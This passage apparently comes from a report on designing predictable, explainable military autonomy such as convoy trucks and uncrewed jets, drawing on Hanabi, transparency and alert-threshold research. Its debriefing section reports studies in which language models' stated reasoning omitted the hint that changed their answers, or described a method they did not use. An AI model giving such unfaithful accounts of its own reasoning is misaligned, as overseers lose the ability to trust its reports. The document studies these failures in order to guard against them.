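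Siu (2021), *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, found no statistical difference between the scores the learned and rule-based agents achieved with people, so a buyer who compared only scores would have rated the agents equal. Yet participants generally viewed the learned agent negatively. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* adds that they found it unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

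Most learned Hanabi agents train by self-play, playing with copies of themselves. This gives them as many games as they need, but it also lets them develop private conventions. For example, two copies may happen to start treating a hint about red cards as "play your oldest card". If that helps the score, training strengthens the habit in both. Another training run may settle on blue instead. Neither choice is better, and an outsider can't work out from the rules of the game which one an agent uses.

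The number of possible conventions grows quickly. Five hints can be paired with five messages in 120 ways, and each pairing works perfectly if both partners use it. Two agents that each settled on a pairing at random would agree completely only 1 time in 120, and on average would read one hint in five correctly. Nolan Bard and colleagues saw this effect in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) when they combined learned agents from separate training runs and the teams scored only slightly more than zero. Three wrong plays end a game of Hanabi, so partners that misread one another fail early.

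The same thing could happen in the convoy. If four trucks trained only with one another, a slight drift to the left might come to mean "obstacle ahead, leave me room". The trucks would cooperate smoothly in every test, but a human driver who joined the convoy would see a truck drifting for no apparent reason.

One remedy is to vary the training partners. Other-Play does this by shuffling interchangeable features, such as the colours, so that an agent gains nothing from giving red a special meaning. Other methods train an agent with a range of partners, but this involves a trade-off. In *Evaluating The Rainbow DQN Agent In Hanabi With Unseen Partners*, self-play agents cooperated poorly with simple rule-based partners they had not trained with, while agents trained with rule-based partners did not score well with copies of themselves.

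Another remedy is to train with a model of a person. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes an agent that won a Hanabi competition. Its developer built a program that imitated the developer's own decisions, then trained the agent with it as a partner. The agent at first played like a person, then found variations that complemented human play. The best earlier rule-based agent averaged 15 points with people, and pairs of people on one online platform averaged 17. However, a single developer's habits may be a poor guide to how other people think. An armed force that trained a planner on its instructors might produce one that suits instructors better than recruits.

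A larger experiment has since changed what the evidence suggests. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) analysed games that 241 people played with eight agents. Each person played four games with one randomly chosen agent and four with another, then rated each agent on teamwork, trust, understanding and predictability. The researchers excluded the first game of each four from their analysis.

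Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained with off-belief learning. The basic version of such an agent relies on what the game itself reveals and does not look for a hidden convention in its partner's moves. Each more advanced version assumes a partner that plays like the version before it. The result shows that people do not object to partners simply because they are learned. It also suggests that the 2021 finding was more about one training method. Siu and colleagues describe the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play as comparable this time, whereas the earlier experiment found a clear preference.

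Training with varied partners did not seem to be enough to make an agent suit people. Other-Play and Any-Play, an agent whose training rewards diversity, had the highest average scores with unfamiliar AI partners, at 16.4 and 16.1, but people gave both low ratings. The three off-belief agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8 with the same pool. Success with many other programs is therefore weak evidence that a program will suit people, perhaps because a wide range of AI partners can still leave out the ways people play.

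An agent's score with a person was also a poor predictor of that person's opinion of it. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation was 0.20, so score accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. People reacted more to moves that looked senseless. They could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable, and 43 per cent of the presses that followed a card the agent had played concerned a card already known to be unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards cards known to be playable is associated with a drop of 9 points on a 35-point rating scale. This estimate should be treated with caution, because in the tests between AI agents only the random agent did this more than about 0.5 per cent of the time.

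Agents with more varied moves tended to get higher ratings. An agent can use a wide range of moves and still be predictable if it makes each one when a partner would expect it. Siu and colleagues also think the pattern could reverse in tasks such as manufacturing, where people may want a partner that does the same thing every time. Driving past soldiers seems closer to manufacturing than to Hanabi in this respect.

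Newer work is adding human partners as a baseline. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. The study's main purpose was to validate questionnaires about cooperation, so it is more useful for measuring teamwork than for choosing a training method. The DoD guidebook still describes the available models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as neither comprehensive nor mature.

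All this evidence comes from a card game played by volunteers who risked, at worst, a smaller payment. It justifies a modest demand on suppliers. Before troops work with a learned planner, its supplier should test it with people who had no part in its training, and ask them to predict its next move as well as rate it.

### Building predictability into the design

Designers can make a component easier to anticipate through training, by restricting what it may do, or by making it announce its next action. The examples in this table are invented.

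| Design choice | Example | Cost in performance | How an enemy could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed operating limit | Trucks stay below 15 km/h where soldiers are on the road | Adds six minutes if 3 km of the route would otherwise allow 30 km/h | Time an ambush more easily |
| Standard manoeuvre | An uncrewed jet always crosses behind the crewed fighter | Takes 50 seconds, when crossing below would take 35 | Know where to look for the second aircraft |
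| Announced intention | A truck signals two seconds before it leaves the lane | The truck travels 8 metres before it can turn | See or hear the signal too |
| Fallback behaviour | A truck stops after two seconds without detector messages | Harmless faults also halt the convoy | Stop the convoy by disrupting the detector |

Operating limits have the best record of the four. The ICRC recommends limits on the task, surroundings, area and length of time in which a system acts by itself, because each reduces the variety of situations it can meet. Most of the autonomous weapons it reviewed in 2019 already had such limits. These weapons mainly defended ships and bases against incoming projectiles, in places with few civilians and for short periods. People nearby can benefit from a limit only if they can tell whether it applies. Someone at the roadside can easily tell when "below 15 km/h near soldiers"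 applies, but would struggle with "below 15 km/h when the detector's average confidence is under 90 per cent" because the detector's confidence is not visible from there.

Restricting a learned planner to standard manoeuvres weakens the case for buying one, since its best plans may be unusual. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to onlookers but turned out to be decisive. Siu and colleagues suggest that designers of cooperative AI should either train such moves out or tell the human partner about them beforehand. For an aircraft, the second option could mean that the planner proposes an unusual path and flies it only if the pilot accepts. This takes some of the pilot's attention, so it is probably worth doing only when the gain is large.

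Announcing what an autonomous truck will do is simpler than explaining why, but the announcement has to stay true long enough for people to act on it. A planner that recalculates the route ten times a second could signal a right turn and then find a slightly better path to the left. The designer can require the truck to finish the announced manoeuvre or stop, except when it must do something else to avoid a collision. The truck will sometimes take a worse path, but a signal that is often wrong is worse than none, because soldiers may step into the space the truck is about to use.

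Fallback behaviour matters because people have the least time to think when something has gone wrong. Brookings gives the example of a machine that cannot identify its targets in bad weather. It might abandon its search and follow another procedure, or search for ever because the condition for the next step is never met. An immediate stop, the obvious fallback for a truck, can be dangerous on a busy highway, as the ICRC points out, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Handing control back to a person can be just as dangerous if that person doesn't know the situation.

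A driverless truck's behaviour is much easier to remember if it has one fallback for nearly all faults, such as braking in a straight line and sounding the horn. In some cases this will be worse than a fallback chosen for the particular fault, such as stopping if the camera fails, crawling if the radio fails or pulling over if the brakes overheat. But soldiers who see a truck behave oddly do not know which fault it has, so they could not tell which of these responses to expect. The main exception for a convoy is an attack, when a stopped truck blocks the road for everyone behind it. A commander could then switch the trucks to a mode in which they keep moving, provided that the soldiers on foot learn of the change before they next rely on a truck to stop.

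### What an enemy can do with predictable behaviour

The last column of the table shows a serious objection to predictable behaviour, which is that attackers can exploit it. Anyone who watches the convoy for a week can learn that the trucks slow down at 15 metres, stop when their cameras fail and sound a horn at any tall object near the lane. They could then delay the convoy cheaply by placing a few upright boards beside the road. Simple error boundaries are even more useful to an attacker. If the detector misses people who kneel, the convoy's own soldiers need to be told for their safety, but an attacker who learns the same fact can use it to get close to a truck.

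Making the trucks erratic would not remove this danger, because learned vision systems have weaknesses that attackers can look for whether or not the operators understand them. The ICRC cites research in which small stickers on a stop sign caused an image recognition system to classify it as a speed limit sign, and it warns that in war users should expect constant, deliberate attempts at deception. An erratic truck could leave its own side unable to predict what it will do, while a determined enemy could still find its weak point by experiment.

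Designers can often give friends information that the enemy lacks. If the convoy has four usable routes and the planner picks one at random each morning, an enemy with enough people to ambush only one has a 25 per cent chance of choosing correctly, while friendly soldiers are told the route over an encrypted radio. It seems sensible to vary the route, timing and order of the vehicles, which matter most to an attacker, and to keep the trucks' behaviour within 30 metres of a person the same on every route, because it protects the people alongside.

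This division works less well for movement that both sides can see. Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception, where a robot chooses a path that makes the wrong goal look likely. An uncrewed jet might do this to mislead an enemy pilot while sending its true path to a friendly pilot over a data link. If the link failed, the jet's movement would mislead both pilots. The jet would need a fallback that the friendly pilot knows in advance, such as returning to a straight course at an agreed height, but the enemy could also predict its path during that fallback.

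Supply trucks near their own troops should mostly be predictable, since soldiers walk beside them every day and attacks are presumably rarer. For an aircraft in combat, the enemy is always watching, and a fixed habit could do more harm than an occasional surprise to the pilot. A commander who knows the threat should decide how predictable a system is, but the designer has to make that choice possible by keeping the behaviours separate, so that someone can vary a truck's route without changing the distance at which it brakes for a person.

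## Explaining outputs to operators

No matter how consistent designers make a truck's behaviour, its operator will sometimes get an output that nobody anticipated and have to decide whether to accept it. Transparency means showing on the screen, during the task, what the component is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. An explanation is an account of why the component produced a particular output, and people often examine it afterwards. Which of the two can help depends largely on how much time is available.

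### How long the operator has

The truck approaching the kneeling soldier is 25 metres away and covers about 4.2 metres a second. If it stops within 8 metres once the operator presses the button, it can travel 17 metres before the operator must press it, which leaves about four seconds to notice the problem and act. A person who reads four words a second could read 16 words in that time and do nothing else. A paragraph about why the detector chose "vegetation" would be too long to be useful, even if it were accurate, but a symbol or a short phrase might help.

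An officer choosing tomorrow's route may have an hour, enough to read the planner's reasons, compare them with a map and ask for alternatives. An investigator has days and can rerun the detector on the recorded picture with parts of it covered. The same component may therefore need to provide a few symbols for one person and a full set of records for another.

The evidence suggests that a good display cannot make up for a lack of time. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. More transparency helped people use the advice accurately, but it did not offset the harm done by the shorter limit. A designer who finds that the operator has only four seconds should probably look for more time before designing a better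 screen, for example by reducing the speed to 5 kilometres an hour, at which the same 17 metres would take 12 seconds to cover.

### The three levels of agent transparency

Designers of military displays often start from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory (*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, 2014). In this model, an agent is a program or robot that acts or gives advice with some independence. The model adapts Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next.

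The last column of this table applies the model to the kneeling soldier. It assumes a truck 2.5 metres wide and a detector that gives the soldier a 70 per cent chance of being vegetation and a 20 per cent chance of being a person.

| Level | What the operator learns | Truck display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | A line along the planned path, marked "holding 15 km/h" |
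| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it considered | "Vegetation: no need to slow" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, how likely that is and how uncertain the forecast is | "Passes 0.35 m from object 0.9 m tall in 6 s; 20% chance of person" |

Each level in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues do not think a display always needs all three. When time is short, the proposed action and the projected outcome may be enough.

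That combination also suits the truck because the truck measures the object's height and position without using the label, so the forecast of a narrow gap would be correct even though the label is wrong. The level 2 line would make the mistake look sensible, because holding speed is right for vegetation. A badly designed level 3 display could do the same with a projection such as "Branches may brush the side", which the planner would have derived from the wrong label.

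According to Chen and colleagues, a good display should lower people's trust in a system that is unreliable, so they do not expect transparency to increase trust in general. They also expect extra information to add to the operator's workload, although the machine can offset some of this by calculating the forecast.

### The IMPACT study and the early evidence

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a US Army study of an agent that helped people defend a base with a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. Each of 53 students completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different amount of transparency in each block. The agent's advice was right in five out of eight missions. Students performed better with more transparency, without an increase in workload, but took a few seconds longer to respond.

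The result is encouraging for planning, where a few seconds rarely matter, but on the road three extra seconds would use up 12.5 of the operator's 17 metres. The students also had good reason to check the advice, because always accepting it would have made them wrong in three missions out of eight. An operator whose detector mislabels one object in a hundred has much less reason to check each label.

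*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early studies for the Australian defence department, including an earlier account of Stowers's work, and found less consistent results. The clearest success came from a study by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, in which people chose between two plans for uncrewed vehicles. Adding the agent's reasoning raised acceptance of correct advice by 11 percentage points, to 87 per cent, and rejection of wrong advice by 12 points, to 67 per cent. Adding information about uncertainty hardly changed acceptance of correct advice but raised rejection of wrong advice to 81 per cent.

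Other studies in the review found that adding information could make explanations less useful. In one, participants guided a convoy of crewed and uncrewed vehicles through a simulated city while an agent suggested route changes. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog, participants accepted less of its wrong advice. This improvement disappeared when the display also showed the time of the report on which the reason was based. In another study, showing predicted outcomes improved people's understanding of what an agent was doing, but there was no clear improvement when the display also showed uncertainty. Results for trust and ease of use were mixed.

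At the higher levels, the researchers added a forecast in one study, uncertainty in another and a timestamp in a third, so we can't conclude that there is a right amount of information and that some of these displays exceeded it. The problem with the convoy display may have been that people did not know what to do with the timestamp. An operator who reads "report 1 hour old" has to work out whether an hour matters for fog. If the display showed "Fog report out of date: check again", the operator would not have to work that out. The age of information is too important to leave out, as the school strike in Minab suggests, so it seems better to turn it into something the operator can act on.

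A later review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes several studies in which greater transparency helped operators make better decisions about automated advice or respond faster to system faults. The disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about which information helps and which errors it helps with.

### Experiments with one task and several displays

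Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments with nearly the same task, which makes the results easier to compare. A participant chooses which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to search an area, and an automated aid recommends one. The right choice depends on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and ease of detection, weighted by their importance to the mission, and on hazards along the route. The most transparent displays include bar charts of the aid's scores and symbols for the hazards it counted. When the aid is wrong, it has left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect, so a careful participant can find the mistake by comparing the charts with the map.

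Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, examined whether such charts help equally with good and poor aids. They gave 193 participants an aid that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable, with charts that showed either the full calculation or only the final scores. With the simpler charts, people who had the weaker aid used its correct advice less than people who had the stronger one. The full charts removed this difference. Across both aids, the full charts raised correct acceptances from 88 to 94 per cent and cut the time people took over a correct decision from 18 seconds to 13.5.

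The full charts did not help people catch the stronger aid's mistakes. Participants rejected 65 per cent of its wrong advice with the full charts and 67 per cent with the simpler ones. With the full charts, they rejected 76 per cent of the weaker aid's wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked less carefully when the aid had usually been right, though the study did not track where they looked. This is a problem for the convoy because an armed force would presumably refuse to field a detector that was right 65 per cent of the time, so most operators will be working with something more like the stronger aid.

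*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested whether confidence labels help people judge when to check an aid's advice more closely, and found no net benefit. The 131 students in the experiment used an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. About half saw each piece of advice labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned, correctly, that such advice was right 90 and 60 per cent of the time respectively. These students rejected 74 per cent of wrong advice labelled "somewhat" confident and 64 per cent of wrong advice labelled "highly" confident, but they also rejected more correct advice when the label showed lower confidence.

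Part of the difficulty is that advice labelled 60 per cent is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the label alone does not justify rejecting it. It does justify checking the advice more closely, but that helps only if the person can find the error. In every 100 missions, the students accepted about seven wrong recommendations, about five of which carried the lower label.

The charts did help in this experiment. Among students who saw no confidence labels, the charts raised acceptance of correct advice from 85 to 91 per cent, while rejection of wrong advice stayed at 72 or 73 per cent. Since 75 in 100 recommendations were right, that amounts to about 82 correct choices in 100 with the simple display and 86 or 87 with the charts. The same students had averaged 84 per cent in 20 practice missions with no aid. The comparison is rough because practice was short and came first, but it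 suggests that the aid may have added nothing without the charts.

Some theorists argue that a recommendation itself discourages people from thinking, and that a machine should supply information and let the person choose. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of recommendations and supporting information separately. Each of the 142 students received no supporting information, a medium amount or a large amount, and completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Students chose the right vehicle in 89 per cent of missions with recommendations and 85 per cent without. Supporting information improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation.

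Students examined the information slightly more carefully without a recommendation, correctly judging whether it was accurate in 94 per cent of missions, compared with 93 per cent when they also had advice. This gain is very small compared with the four-point loss in accuracy. But the case for combining information with advice is not quite settled, because the benefit of information did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The recommendations were right 82.5 per cent of the time, and withholding them might work better if the aid were less accurate.

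Designers can also let operators ask for detail when they want it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this, with 73 and 88 students. The students asked for the fuller display in 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. In the first, they asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Twelve of the 73 students and 21 of the 88 never asked. Being able to choose did not improve accuracy over either fixed display.

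A "why?" button is therefore a poor safeguard against errors in cases that look easy, such as the kneeling soldier who looks like an ordinary bush. It may still be useful for keeping detail off a crowded screen. Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six experiments from the series. On average, the fuller display led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster and report less workload, but not to reject more wrong advice.

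In Mercado's study, by contrast, people did reject wrong advice more often, and the content of the displays may explain the difference. According to Bhaskara, the supporting information in that study was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so people who read it had sound evidence against the advice. In the Australian experiments, the charts contained the aid's mistake too. Learned components will probably be more like the Australian aid, because a reason generated from a wrong label will usually contain the same error.

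Nearly all these participants were students in their first few hours with a simplified task. Trained operators may check labels more carefully, or they may check less because the labels have been correct for months.

### Explaining the system before the task

Designers can also explain a system's outputs during training, before operators use it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an aid that was right in 28 of 32 turns. The students learned beforehand that the aid weighed safety, efficiency and the rules for passing other ships. They followed 72 per cent of its correct advice to turn, compared with 66 per cent in an earlier study. The explanation may partly account for the difference, but the earlier aid did not take the passing rules into account, so the students may simply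 have preferred the new aid's advice.

In a second experiment, with 56 students, half saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation. The figure made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice, whether right or wrong. The narrow range of the figures may partly explain this. They ran only from 65 to 80 per cent, while the aid was right 59 per cent of the time on hard problems and every time on easy ones. A student who saw "78 per cent" could not know that advice with such a figure was always right.

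Students who trusted the ship's aid more tended to follow it more, but in the first experiment trust accounted for only about 20 per cent of the variation in compliance. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for recording what people do. For the convoy, a great advantage of explaining the detector in advance is that it takes no time on the road. A lesson such as "The detector relies heavily on upright shapes, so check anything low and close to the lane" takes seconds to teach, but it should be taught only if testing has shown it to be true.

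### Methods of explaining a single output

The aid in the Australian experiments added up scores by a known rule, so its designers could display the sum. A neural network has no such sum, so engineers have to construct an explanation another way.

Feature attribution divides responsibility for an output among the parts of the input. In a simple version, engineers cover part of a picture, run the detector again and record how far the score falls. Suppose the kneeling soldier's "vegetation" score is 97 with both the poncho's green colour and its ragged outline visible, 70 with only the colour, 50 with only the outline and 30 with neither. Removing the colour lowers the score by 47 points, and removing the outline lowers it by 27. Those losses add up to 74, although the two features together raised the score by only 67.

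Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging over the orders in which the features could be added:

- Colour adds 40 points if it comes first (70 − 30) and 47 if it comes second (97 − 50), so its share is 43.5.
- Outline adds 20 points if it comes first (50 − 30) and 27 if it comes second (97 − 70), so its share is 23.5.

The shares now add up to 67. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations to try, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

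An operator could see from this that the detector relied mainly on colour. But a real bush might produce the same shares, so the operator could not tell from them whether the label was right. Attribution is more useful to developers, who may find over hundreds of pictures that the score for "vehicle" depends on the road underneath. But they need to test the method first. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned parameters with random numbers and found that some popular methods still highlighted much the same parts of the pictures, so those highlights could not have been showing what the networks had learned.

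Explanation by example retrieves training pictures that the model represents as similar to the input. If the 20 pictures nearest to that of the soldier all show bushes, and no picture in the training set shows a person in a poncho, an investigator has found a gap that the developers can fill. The method suits people who know the subject but not the mathematics. However, the model's measure of similarity may be part of the problem, and secrecy rules may prevent one ally from showing its training pictures to another.

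A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" Tim Miller argued in an influential 2019 review that people usually want this kind of answer. One way to give it is to identify a small change that would have produced the other output. For example, a route planner might report that it chose a bridge rather than a ford that takes 20 minutes longer, but would have chosen the ford if the chance of damage to the bridge had been above 20 per cent. An officer who has just combined two allied reports and put that chance at 31 per cent can see at once that the recommendation no longer holds.

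When an explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, the person has to be able to recognise that change. "The label would have been 'person' if these 300 pixels had been slightly lighter" may be true of the detector but useless to everyone beside the road. Usually, many different changes would have altered the output, and whoever chooses which to present influences what the operator will think mattered.

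The US defence research agency DARPA funded work on all these approaches in its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. In a retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make performance worse. Explanations were most helpful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases.

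That last finding seems to conflict with the Australian results. The programme covered many tasks and kinds of explanation, some of which probably exposed the AI's errors more plainly than a bar chart with a missing symbol. The finding is a reason to test an explanation on wrong outputs, but it does not guarantee that the explanation will help with them.

### Explanations that only increase agreement

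In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people worked on text tasks with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the team's accuracy more than showing the AI's confidence alone.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones from the general tendency to agree. Its measure of discrimination is:

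d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means a person accepts wrong outputs as readily as right ones. In this invented example, an explanation leaves d′ at about 1.3 but makes people accept outputs more often.

| Display | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct decisions per 100, if 80 outputs are right | Correct decisions per 100, if 50 outputs are right |
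|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 40% | 80 | 72.5 |
| Explanation | 94% | 60% | 83.2 | 67 |

The explanation seems to work in easier conditions, where the component is usually right and agreeing with it produces more correct decisions, but it does harm in harder conditions. A supplier who tested it only in clear weather could truthfully report an improvement and still sell a display that worsens operators' decisions in dust.

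The Australian charts helped students tell right advice from wrong in the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues (average d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15). But students also became more inclined to agree with the advice, so they accepted more of the correct advice while the share of wrong advice they rejected barely changed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each mistake, and the improvement is worth little if rejecting correct advice wastes fuel but accepting wrong advice kills someone.

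Explanations seem most likely to reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help, and reported in 2023 that explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer less work to check. A person can check a highlighted route through a maze by looking for places where it crosses a wall, but a highlighted patch of green on a poncho gives them nothing comparable to check.

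Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance by methods such as asking for a person's own decision first, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Asking for an initial opinion seems worthwhile for an officer judging whether a bridge is intact, since it takes perhaps a minute, but the truck operator doesn't have that much time.

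### Debriefing autonomy through a language model

After a training flight, pilots go over what each of them did and why. The US Air Force plans to debrief autonomous systems in a similar way, through a language model that people can question in ordinary English. Pilots could then ask about the moment that surprised them instead of searching through engineering logs.

The language model may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the manoeuvre. Suppose a pilot asks why an uncrewed jet crossed below the fighter when it usually crosses behind. The language model answers that the jet was avoiding cloud. There was cloud nearby, and the answer sounds like something a wingman would say, but the pilot cannot tell whether the planner took the cloud into account.

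Research published in 2025 gives good reason to be cautious even about a model's description of its own work. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions, then looked at cases where a model had changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

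Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced the internal steps by which a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one, instead of the steps it had used.

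Much newer models are now available, and anyone who buys a debriefing tool should repeat such tests on the model inside it. Even a language model that described its own reasoning perfectly may still be unable to explain the actions of a separate program that flies the jet, because it has access only to what that program recorded. If the records contain positions and commands but not the alternatives that the planner considered, any answer to "why?" is a guess.

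The mission autonomy should therefore record, for each major decision, the options it compared, the score of each and the information it used. The language model can then find the relevant entry, explain it in plain words and link to it. For the jet, the explanation might read, "Crossing below was chosen over crossing behind because it was faster (35 seconds against 50)." When no entry covers the question, the tool should reply that the cause is unknown.

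Testers can check the answers by replaying the flight in a simulator with the supposed cause removed. If the jet still crosses below without the cloud, the cloud was probably not the reason. If testers do this for 40 answers and the manoeuvre changes in 30 of them, the replays support 75 per cent of the answers. The other ten may still be correct, because two factors may each have been enough to produce the manoeuvre, and removing only one would change nothing. Testers would have to remove both to find out.

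Until a tool has passed a test like this, it seems reasonable to use it to find the right part of a recording, but unwise to rely on its answers to decide who was at fault or what to teach the next crew.

### Choosing what to show

A design team could work through these steps for each decision that a person makes with the component's help.

1. Write down the decision, who makes it and how many seconds that person has. If the time is too short for any display to help, change the task first, for example by slowing the trucks.
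2. List the errors the component is likely to make, and the evidence that would reveal each one to this person. For a soldier labelled as vegetation, the evidence is the picture and the object's height and distance from the path. Leave out anything the system worked out from the label.
3. Show the planned action and the expected result, in a form the person can take in within the time available. Add a reason only if it would help the person catch one of the listed errors.
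4. Put stable facts about the component's weak points into training, where they cost no time during the task.
5. Record the input, the model version, the alternatives and what was on the operator's screen, so that people can examine the decision later.
6. Test the display against a simpler one, at working speed and with people like the real operators. Include enough wrong outputs to count, and report acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately. If operators accept 20 of 50 wrong labels with the simple display and 28 of 50 with the explanation, redesign or remove the explanation, even if they say they prefer it.
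7. Repeat the test in the conditions where the component is least accurate. For the trucks, that means dust.

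## Designing displays, alerts and transfers of control

The operator's alert sounded only for objects labelled as people, so it did not sound for the soldier kneeling in a poncho. Designers could make the alert more sensitive, but it would then also sound for wet bushes. The right setting depends on how rare real hazards are and how operators behave after weeks of false alarms.

### Setting an alert threshold

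A detector can score each segment of road for how likely it is to contain a hazard, and sound an alert when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the four supply trucks drive 10,000 100-metre segments between them, and 100 of these contain a hazard. With a low threshold, the detector finds 95 per cent of the hazards and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the 9,900 clear segments. With a high threshold, it finds 80 per cent of the hazards and gives a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of the clear segments.

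| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 95 | 80 |
| Hazards missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alerts | 495 | About 50 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 16% | 62% |
| Alerts per hour, at 15 km/h | 35 | 8 |

A supplier could fairly describe the loose setting as 95 per cent accurate, yet five in six of its alerts are false, because clear segments outnumber hazards by 99 to 1. On a quieter road with 10 hazards in 10,000 segments, 2 per cent of alerts at the loose setting and 14 per cent at the strict setting would be true. A contract should therefore specify how common hazards will be, as well as the detection and false-alarm rates.

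The strict threshold produces about 445 fewer false alerts than the loose one but misses 15 more hazards, or one extra miss for every 30 false alerts avoided. The loose threshold seems better if a missed hazard does more than 30 times as much harm as a false alert, as it surely does when the hazard is a person in front of a truck.

That calculation assumes that the operator responds to every alert. If the operator responds to only 60 per cent of alerts at the loose setting but 95 per cent at the strict one, they will respond to 57 hazards at the loose setting and 76 at the strict one. The loose setting does better only if the operator responds to more than 80 per cent of its alerts. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. An operator who did the same when only 16 per cent of alerts were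 true would leave most alerts, and probably most real hazards, unanswered.

The designer can use both thresholds by having each truck slow to 5 kilometres an hour for any segment above the loose threshold and sound an alert only above the strict one. The operator would then hear about 130 alerts, while the trucks slowed silently for another 460 segments, 15 of them with real hazards. Each silent slowdown adds 48 seconds, and together they add about 9 per cent to the driving time. The delay seems worthwhile on most supply runs, though perhaps not under fire.

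### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, distinguishes what people do when an alert sounds from what they do when it is silent. False alarms mainly make people respond to alerts slowly or not at all. When the system misses real events, people stop assuming they are safe when it is silent, so they watch the video more closely and have less attention for other tasks.

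Misses and false alarms have overlapping effects on how people use a warning aid. In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley gave people a tracking task and an aid that warned of system failures. An aid prone to misses mainly made people less willing to take its silence as a sign that the system was working. An aid prone to false alarms had this effect too, but it also made people respond less to alerts and harmed overall performance more.

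Experienced people with a good view of the evidence may cope better with false alerts. Wickens and colleagues examined nearly 500 conflict alerts at US air traffic control centres in 2009. Almost half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. The controllers could see the aircraft on their own radar screens and had often noticed the conflict before the alert. The truck operator, who looks at each feed for three seconds in every twelve, has much less chance to notice a problem before an alert.

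Operators are also more likely to learn of a false alarm than of a miss, because every false alarm interrupts them, while most missed hazards cause no accident and may never come to their attention. Even with the strict threshold, the four trucks would miss only about one hazard an hour, and would usually pass it safely. An operator could easily conclude that the detector is oversensitive but never misses a hazard. Reviewing recorded misses in training would help to correct that belief.

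### Automation bias in aircraft identification

An operator who fails to act because no alert sounded makes an error of omission, while one who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission. Experiments on automation bias in military tasks have mostly examined errors of commission.

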